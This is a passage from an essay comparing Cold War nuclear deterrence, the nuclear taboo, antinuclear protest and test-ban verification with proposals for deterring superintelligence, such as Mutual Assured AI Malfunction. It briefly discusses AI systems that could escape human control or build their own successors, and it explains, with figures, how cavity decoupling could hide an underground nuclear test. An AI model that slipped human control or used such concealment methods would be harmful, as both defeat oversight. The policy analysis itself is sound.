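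Others wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Strategists distinguish preventive war, an attack on a threat that is still some way off, from pre-emption, an attack on an enemy who seems about to strike.

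Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and it would have been hard to carry out in any case. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. The CIA also forecast the first Soviet test poorly, so it could not have warned Truman when the Soviet Union was about to get the bomb.

### Counting what would be left

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND, a research institute it funded, where to put its bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, treated this as a question of how the bombers could survive a surprise attack. The Air Force planned to send its medium bombers to bases near the Soviet Union when war came, which saved fuel but put them within easy reach of Soviet bombers. Wohlstetter's team calculated that about 120 Soviet bombs could destroy most of the medium bombers. The team recommended keeping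 them in the United States and using the foreign bases only to refuel, and the Air Force largely agreed.

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, attacked the assumption that two nuclear-armed countries deter each other automatically. A retaliating force has to survive the first attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. A 1959 summary of the same title in Air & Space Forces Magazine said that deterrence depends on the forces a country would have left after an attack, rather than on its total forces, and used this to argue for overwhelming American strength. Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen proposed more specific remedies in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, such as dispersing the bombers, keeping some in the air during an emergency and building more hardened launch sites. Because dispersal gives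 more people access to weapons, they also suggested locks that would open only with a code from a responsible command.

### Schelling on threats

The economist Thomas Schelling asked why anyone would believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. One answer in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is commitment, or making it difficult for oneself to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack that killed American soldiers would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. A government can also raise the risk of a war neither side fully controls and let the other side decide whether to go on.

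The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), compares conventional war to a wrestling match and nuclear crises to an auction. The stronger wrestler usually wins, but in a nuclear crisis each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can prevail. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

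Schelling's other main idea was the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. So a country is safer when its enemy's weapons are hard to destroy, because the enemy then has less reason to fire in haste.

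### McNamara's test

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted a limit on the number of missiles the armed services could demand. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability, after absorbing a surprise attack, to kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroy about two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. His analysts estimated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached their targets:

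| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

Beyond 400 warheads, additional weapons would have destroyed almost no more industry. The thresholds for deterrence came from these diminishing returns as much as from any knowledge of what would deter Soviet leaders. When both sides can meet such thresholds, the result is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Donald Brennan, a critic who thought this was an absurd goal, popularised the name because of its initials.

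### What makes the balance stable

The theory implies at least four conditions for stability:

- each side has forces that would survive a first strike, known as a second-strike capability;
- each side can tell who attacked it;
- each side believes the other would carry out its threats;
- each side knows roughly which acts would trigger them.

The first condition depends on the design of the weapons as well as their number. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If two warheads are aimed at the same silo and fail independently, the chance that the silo is destroyed is 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

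| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Silos destroyed | 80 | 96 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 800 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 20 | 40 |

If two countries each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, an attacker uses all 100 of its warheads to destroy 80 and has none left. With ten warheads on each missile, it uses 200 to destroy 960. The victim could still destroy 40 cities, and real arsenals include submarines, so a surprise attack would still be irrational. But in a crisis where both governments expect war, firing first would leave a government with 800 warheads, while waiting to be attacked would leave it with 40. Each government knows that the other has made the same calculation. Later US–Soviet treaties tried to limit multiple-warhead missiles for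 this reason.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, while the United States already had dozens.

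Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built more missiles to catch up with those the United States had actually built, and Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

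### 1962 and 1983

No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war, and deterrence is a plausible reason. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both accepted a deal they might otherwise have rejected because they feared what would happen without one. But some of the worst dangers came from people neither leader was directing. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped talk him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

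On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. It had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. That November, some Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer, an exercise in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack.

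The absence of nuclear war so far does not prove that the risk was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since the first Soviet test, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. Moral inhibition, as well as deterrence, may explain part of the restraint. AI could make it harder for officers to recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI in command systems could leave officers less time to judge and make them too willing to trust the machine.

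### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If only one country had superintelligence, they expect it would either dominate every other country or lose control of the system. Because either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

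The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate through cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, to attacks on other targets. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and build their own successors. The threat is meant to make rivals hold back, because they would expect to lose the project anyway. To keep attacks limited, the plan would put data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them, and have governments discuss their red lines and inspect one another's facilities.

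This is much closer to Groves's idea of 1946 than to Brodie's. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls it pre-emption and compares it to attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. In the older vocabulary, though, striking a project months before it could produce a weapon would be preventive.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three steps, assuming the United States is ahead of China. For the prediction to hold, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70% likely, in Delaney's estimate). China must then delay the American project by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). The combined probability is about 25%. These figures are guesses, but they show that a plan can be likely to fail even when each of its steps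 is fairly likely to succeed.

### Testing MAIM against the four conditions

Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War balance depended on survivable forces, so that neither side could disarm the other, while MAIM depends on each side being able to wreck the other's projects. Each government would have to watch for the moment to attack, as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging a system of pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. Their reply answers the objection that the analogy is bad, but it doesn't remove the pressure to strike first.

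Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that victims could tell who had attacked them, since AI could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the prospect of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. Their argument works for simple denial, but less well for their escalation ladder, where early attacks are meant to warn a rival that a particular country will go further. A victim who blames the wrong country may also retaliate against it.

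The threats may be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would take a great risk by launching one. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and chips from a supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years.

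David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, both sides sabotaged each other and carried on. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result in a simple model of a single encounter. The United States and China would grow most if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival. They may be right, but a slower race with constant sabotage would be much less stable than the name MAIM suggests.

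Red lines are the weakest point in applying nuclear deterrence to AI. A missile launch is a single event, but research becomes a little more automated with every model, so a country could move towards full automation in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work, and that nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response. But a country can avoid attacking a power grid without giving up anything it was already doing, whereas AI companies would have to stop short of an unclear line while doing ordinary, profitable work.

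### Could anyone see it coming?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies would watch chips and data centres but might miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed less computing than they expected. A government could miss a breakthrough or mistake a new cloud service for a bid for dominance. American intelligence made both kinds of error in the Cold War, when it was late to warn of the Soviet bomb and later overestimated the Soviet missile force. The supposed missile gap did not lead to war, partly because the United States responded by building more missiles rather than bombing Soviet ones, whereas under MAIM the same mistake could start an attack.

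Spying would also look like theft, since information that reveals a rival's progress may help a country copy it. Abecassis considers the plan to use threats to obtain inspections circular, because a country needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Abecassis about how much time there would be to respond. They expect recursive self-improvement to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, while Abecassis thinks it could be too fast. The question has become more pressing because, according to Arms Control Today, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could see these more easily, but such a line would also stop a great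 deal of harmless AI.

### What would an AI second strike be?

A hidden copy of a model's weights could survive almost any attack on data centres, but it is a poor equivalent of a nuclear-armed submarine. A country can retaliate with a surviving submarine, while surviving weights do little until someone finds chips to run them on. Their owner could then resume the AI race, which makes sabotage less worthwhile but does not hurt the saboteur.

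Some strategists would therefore make AI systems harder to attack. Mazarr proposes pledges not to strike first and AI infrastructure that is dispersed and better defended. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, including ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. This approach follows Wohlstetter more closely than MAIM does, and it reduces the temptation to attack during a crisis. But it removes the restraint that Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted, because a project that can survive sabotage can continue to superintelligence. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would probably be temporary anyway as hardware and algorithms improve,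 though it finds that racing also raises the risk of escalation.

### If one country's lead lasted

For now, the real second strike is still nuclear, and Fearon argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to change this. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost at once, through thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or put missile submarines in large lakes. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

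These countermeasures take time. The first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines should take eleven years to build, and the class will serve until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If AI greatly accelerated weapons research, the country that was behind might discover weaknesses in its forces faster than it could fix them. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, stresses that a government may attack because it believes this is about to happen, even if the belief is wrong.

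A lead of a few months in AI would probably not be enough to escape retaliation. A lead that kept growing for years might be enough, and the leading country could then threaten others without putting its own cities at risk. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had that freedom once each could destroy the other.

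## The norm against nuclear use and the movements against the bomb

The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982. Neither enemy had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation cannot explain this restraint. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues that part of the reason is moral, because leaders and the public came to believe over time that a civilised country does not use nuclear weapons first. Tannenwald calls this belief a taboo and claims only that it, along with deterrence and luck, made nuclear use less likely.

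### How the taboo formed

In the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary, as most new weapons had. Tannenwald's later article *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) gives much of the credit for preventing this to protest movements, the United Nations and countries without the bomb. The US government resisted their efforts because it relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first. The taboo against nuclear use had already begun to form when the military stalemate between the superpowers strengthened it in the 1960s.

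The taboo rules out the use of any nuclear weapon, however small. Many officers held instead that a weapon is neutral and that its morality depends on the target. A taboo based on that view would have allowed a small nuclear bomb against troops in a desert. The line between nuclear and other weapons is easy to recognise, but Tannenwald stresses that people had to draw it, and then defend it as designers produced smaller bombs.

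### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

In November 1950, with Chinese troops driving back American forces in Korea, President Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using atomic weapons. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington in alarm. Truman's military chiefs cited world opinion as well as practical objections to using the bomb. They had few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening.

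Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on them "would have to be destroyed". In May his National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if peace talks collapsed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have held. But Eisenhower and Dulles, who both resented the taboo, had admitted in private that it limited them, and they had no obvious reason to pretend.

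By the 1960s officials were reluctant even to study nuclear use. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, the US commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options, and Washington shut it down for fear of a leak. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, had already proposed using nuclear explosions to propel metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. State Department officials rejected this too, even with the explosion taking place inside the United States, so their objection did not depend on how much harm the weapon would do.

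Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush privately decided against nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons, though his government let Iraq think otherwise. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." Tannenwald also finds that the stigma on nuclear weapons has the unwelcome effect of drawing attention away from other ways of killing civilians, such as the destruction of Iraq's electricity and water systems, which led to many deaths from disease.

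### Was it just prudence?

Realists, who explain states' actions in terms of power and interest, can account for each of these cases without a taboo. Bombs were scarce in 1950, a nuclear attack on North Vietnam might have brought in China, and the coalition against Iraq could win without nuclear weapons. The political scientist T. V. Paul instead describes a "tradition" of non-use, which governments keep because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent for others.

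Tannenwald answers that some of these practical reasons were effects of the taboo. Truman's forces were unready for nuclear war on the battlefield partly because he had shown little interest in preparing for it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any practical obstacle could count as evidence for it. The two explanations also overlap. Eisenhower's worry about losing allies was prudent, but the allies would have left because they thought the weapon abhorrent.

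### Asking the public

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to distinguish between the explanations in an experiment, published in 2013 as *Atomic Aversion*. A representative sample of Americans read a news story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both options had a 90% chance of success and would kill equal numbers of civilians, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, about half did. Many opponents of nuclear use cited the precedent it would set, which fits Paul's account better than Tannenwald's.

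Sagan and Valentino's next survey, in July 2015, recreated Truman's 1945 choice. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, killing 2,403 sailors, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, and Congress declares war. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. An early newspaper summary reported a sample of 620 people. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version from autumn 2024, with 2,957 online volunteers and different numbers of American deaths.

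| Survey | Strike | American soldiers saved | Iranian civilians killed | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nuclear | 20,000 | 100,000 | 56% preferred it |
| 2015 | Conventional | 20,000 | 100,000 | 67% preferred it |
| 2015 | Nuclear | 20,000 | 2 million | 60% approved |
| 2024 | Nuclear | Not stated | 100,000 | 14% preferred it |
| 2024 | Nuclear | 40,000 | 100,000 | 50% preferred it |
| 2024 | Nuclear | Not stated | 2 million | 15% preferred it |
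| 2024 | Nuclear | 40,000 | 2 million | 36% preferred it |

The 60% is not directly comparable with the other figures, because people may approve of a president's decision that they would not have made themselves. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* reports the same 60% approval for the strike that would kill 100,000, so a twentyfold rise in deaths made no difference. The 11-point gap between the conventional and nuclear strikes suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons as such, but not a strong one. Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public would be unlikely to restrain a president in wartime, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

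Support was lower in 2024, when only half the respondents supported the smaller strike even with 40,000 American lives at stake. The two samples differ, however, because the later survey recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from an online panel. The share of Americans who think the United States should not have used any atomic bombs in 1945 also rose, from 4.3% that year to 14.4% in 2015 and 36.7% in 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

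In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, the main reply to the Iran survey, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated one of the survey's questions with variations. More than 80% of their respondents agreed that nobody should ever attack civilians in war. UMass Amherst reports that respondents asked to think about law and ethics beforehand were much less likely to support the strike. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and a colleague later asked whether such surveys themselves weaken people's respect for the laws of war.

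These replies show that public opinion on nuclear use is easy to move. In a real crisis, a public debate about law could turn people against a strike, while nightly pictures of dead soldiers could turn them toward one. Respondents in the experiments also consider a nuclear strike that is sure to end or shorten the war, a certainty no president can have. The experiments are a fair test of whether the public has a taboo, but a weaker test of whether officials do. Officials provide most of Tannenwald's evidence and would make the decision.

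### Russia's threats since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and he put his nuclear forces on higher alert. That September he threatened to use every available means to defend territory Russia was annexing and said he was not bluffing. American officials took the danger seriously and privately warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons. In November the leaders of the G20, a group that includes Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible. Two years later Russia changed its official doctrine to allow nuclear use in more circumstances.

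Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, even when its army was retreating in late 2022. A taboo would explain that, but so would American warnings, the risk of losing Chinese and Indian support, and doubts about what one bomb would achieve on a front hundreds of kilometres long. The norm against making nuclear threats has fared worse. Putin's warnings probably helped to delay Western deliveries of long-range weapons. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association describes nuclear-armed states once again trying to bully countries without nuclear weapons.

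### What the movements asked for and got

Mass protest began with fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. About 30 million Japanese signed petitions against the bomb. In the United States, a citizens' committee in St. Louis started collecting children's baby teeth in December 1958. Fallout contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in growing bones and teeth. Families eventually sent in roughly 300,000 teeth, and the early results, published in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising as testing increased. The 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, which addressed the complaint about fallout but did not stop weapons development.

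Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its bombs whatever other countries did. Its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew tens of thousands of people, and in 1960 CND persuaded the Labour Party's conference to back the policy. The party reversed itself a year later. CND revived in the 1980s, when NATO planned to put American cruise missiles in Britain, but it never achieved its main aim.

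The American Freeze campaign asked for less. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and verify each other's compliance. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York, and that November voters approved the Freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and no freeze followed.

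The latest campaign tried to strengthen the stigma through law. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, having, using or threatening to use them. It came into force in January 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful to own, as happened with landmines, though landmines mattered much less to the countries that gave them up than nuclear weapons do to the countries that have them.

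### Did protest restrain governments?

The historian Lawrence Wittner, author of the three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, credits popular pressure with much of governments' restraint. One case, which Tannenwald also discusses, is Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam in the autumn of 1969. Planners considered using nuclear weapons to cut supply routes. Huge demonstrations took place that October, and President Nixon cancelled the plan. He wrote in his memoirs that the furor over the war had undermined it. But the marchers were protesting the war and didn't know about the plan, Nixon's secretaries of state and defense opposed it, and Nixon had reason to blame protesters for the failure of his ultimatum.

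Wittner's case is stronger for arms control. In November 1981, after large marches in Europe, President Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials expected a refusal and valued the offer mainly as an answer to the protesters. NATO began deploying the missiles in 1983 despite the protests. In 1987 a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to a treaty on much the same terms. Protest had helped bring about the offer, but the treaty also required a change of leadership in Moscow.

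The movements did best when they asked for something a government could grant without giving up its weapons. If Wittner means that protest explains the absence of nuclear war, he goes too far, because deterrence also operated in those years. But without the movements, Dulles would have found it much easier to make the bomb an ordinary weapon.

### What would alarm people about AI?

Harm from AI is usually harder to attribute than the destruction of Hiroshima, because a fraud, a cyberattack or a lost job has other causes too. Even a disaster clearly caused by AI might not lead to restraint. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and Stalin responded by speeding up the Soviet bomb programme. A spectacular demonstration of AI's power could likewise persuade governments that they need more of it.

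Fallout may be the more useful precedent. It was invisible, and doctors could not trace any particular cancer to it, but scientists outside the government could measure it in children's teeth. For AI, the nearest equivalent so far may be data centres' use of electricity and water. Neighbours can check this against their bills, and it has set off local protests across the United States. But it has little to do with the fear that AI could escape human control. Fallout was also a minor danger compared with nuclear war, and the campaign built on it won a correspondingly narrow victory. Protests over a data centre's electricity use may only lead to the data centre being moved or given its own power station.

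Campaigners who fear superintelligence itself have asked for much more. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems, though its early demonstrations were tiny compared with the antinuclear protests of 1982. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it.

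In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

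The bill lists traits in an attempt to draw a line as clear as the one people came to draw between nuclear and conventional weapons. But lawyers could argue for years over whether a model has a precursor trait, whereas it is clear whether a nuclear explosion has happened. Ordinary people would also have given up little under the Freeze, which only required governments to stop testing and adding weapons. A pause on AI would require companies to forgo profits and customers to wait for better products, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Casar's narrower target may be easier to defend, although AI already does some of the work of building its successors.

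### Promises about human control

The United States and China have twice agreed on a norm for military AI without writing a treaty. The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not specify what counts as "major" or what a human must do to be "involved". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise will work.

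The nuclear taboo shows that an unwritten norm can last for decades, but the whole world would know within hours if someone used a nuclear weapon. By contrast, outsiders cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. AI is also used well before the final decision. Kimball quotes the head of US nuclear forces saying in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to how the command analyses data, and warns that commanders may come to use it to select weapons and targets.

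The 2024 survey about Iran suggests why those earlier steps matter. When respondents could choose only between a ground war and a bomb that would kill 2 million people, 27.6% chose the bomb. When the researchers added a bomb that would kill 100,000, the share choosing either bomb rose to 40%. Some respondents called the smaller bomb a bargain. A president would probably think harder than a paid respondent, but an AI system that drew up the list of options could influence the choice in the same way, and both governments could still say that a human had made it.

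## Test bans: limiting a weapon by limiting its trials

Protests over fallout helped produce the first treaty on nuclear testing, in 1963. Many of its supporters wanted cleaner air, but they also hoped that weapon designers who could not test new bombs would stop inventing them.

### What a test teaches

A crude bomb may not need a test. The United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one before, though it tested the more complicated plutonium bomb first. Hydrogen bombs are harder to predict. Each uses a fission bomb as a trigger, which designers usually "boost" with a little fusion gas to save weight. If the trigger releases slightly too little energy, the rest of the weapon may fail.

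What designers learn from a test depends on its yield, the energy released, measured in tons of TNT. Liang (2026) summarises what different yields allow in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Tests below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield fission weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton (1,000 tons), designers can improve implosion designs and check some compact weapons. Proving a new hydrogen bomb generally takes a larger explosion. A ban therefore can't prevent a first crude bomb, but it can make light, reliable hydrogen bombs much harder to develop.

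### The moratorium and the missing inspections

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, without a treaty or agreed inspections. A year later Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Two months after resuming, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. A test series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had evidently been preparing theirs during the negotiations.

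By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how many times a year inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Khrushchev offered three inspections, and the United States wanted seven, down from an earlier request for twenty. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but an inspector could also be a spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from seismic measurements, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, so a compromise of five inspections might not have settled the dispute.

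The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

### Measuring an explosion from far away

An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. Location and depth also help distinguish tests from earthquakes. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep or in the wrong place to be nuclear tests.

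Seismologists estimate the yield from the magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means waves ten times as large. The National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* gives a formula for the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, where *W* is the yield in kilotons:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀ *W*

For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. This assumes the explosion is fully coupled, meaning the device sits tightly in the rock and transfers its energy to it efficiently.

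A cheat could instead explode the device in a large cavity, where the pressure spreads over the walls and barely deforms the rock. In 1966 the United States tried this with a 0.38-kiloton device in a Mississippi salt dome, and the waves were about 70 times smaller. If a one-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan were muffled equally well:

4.45 − log₁₀ 70 = 4.45 − 1.85 = 2.60

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives a similar figure, 2.4, for deep salt at Azgir, also in Kazakhstan. Such a test would look like an ordinary explosion of about 15 tons, and mines and quarries produce many of these.

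Muffling is difficult in practice. Muffling a one-kiloton explosion in salt takes a cavity about 50 metres across and a kilometre down, so a country hiding a test would have to remove about 65,000 cubic metres of salt without attracting attention. Radioactive gas might also leak out. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across, which was too small for full muffling. The seismic waves were only 12 to 15 times smaller than they would have been without the cavity, and stations as far away as Canada recorded them. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1988 that nobody could credibly hide a test above 10 kilotons, but that monitors could not confidently identify muffled tests below one or two kilotons.

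### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Monitors now had to measure the yield of explosions as well as detect them, and this led to a long quarrel about cheating.

The trouble was partly geological, because hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the colder rock under eastern Kazakhstan transmits them well. The National Academies' formula for the magnitude of a Nevada test is 3.87 + 0.86 × log₁₀ *W*, where *W* is the yield in kilotons. A Soviet test of 50 kilotons would register 5.76 by the Kazakhstan formula. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get 157 kilotons and mistake a legal test for a violation. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) blamed false claims of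 Soviet cheating on a failure to allow properly for such differences.

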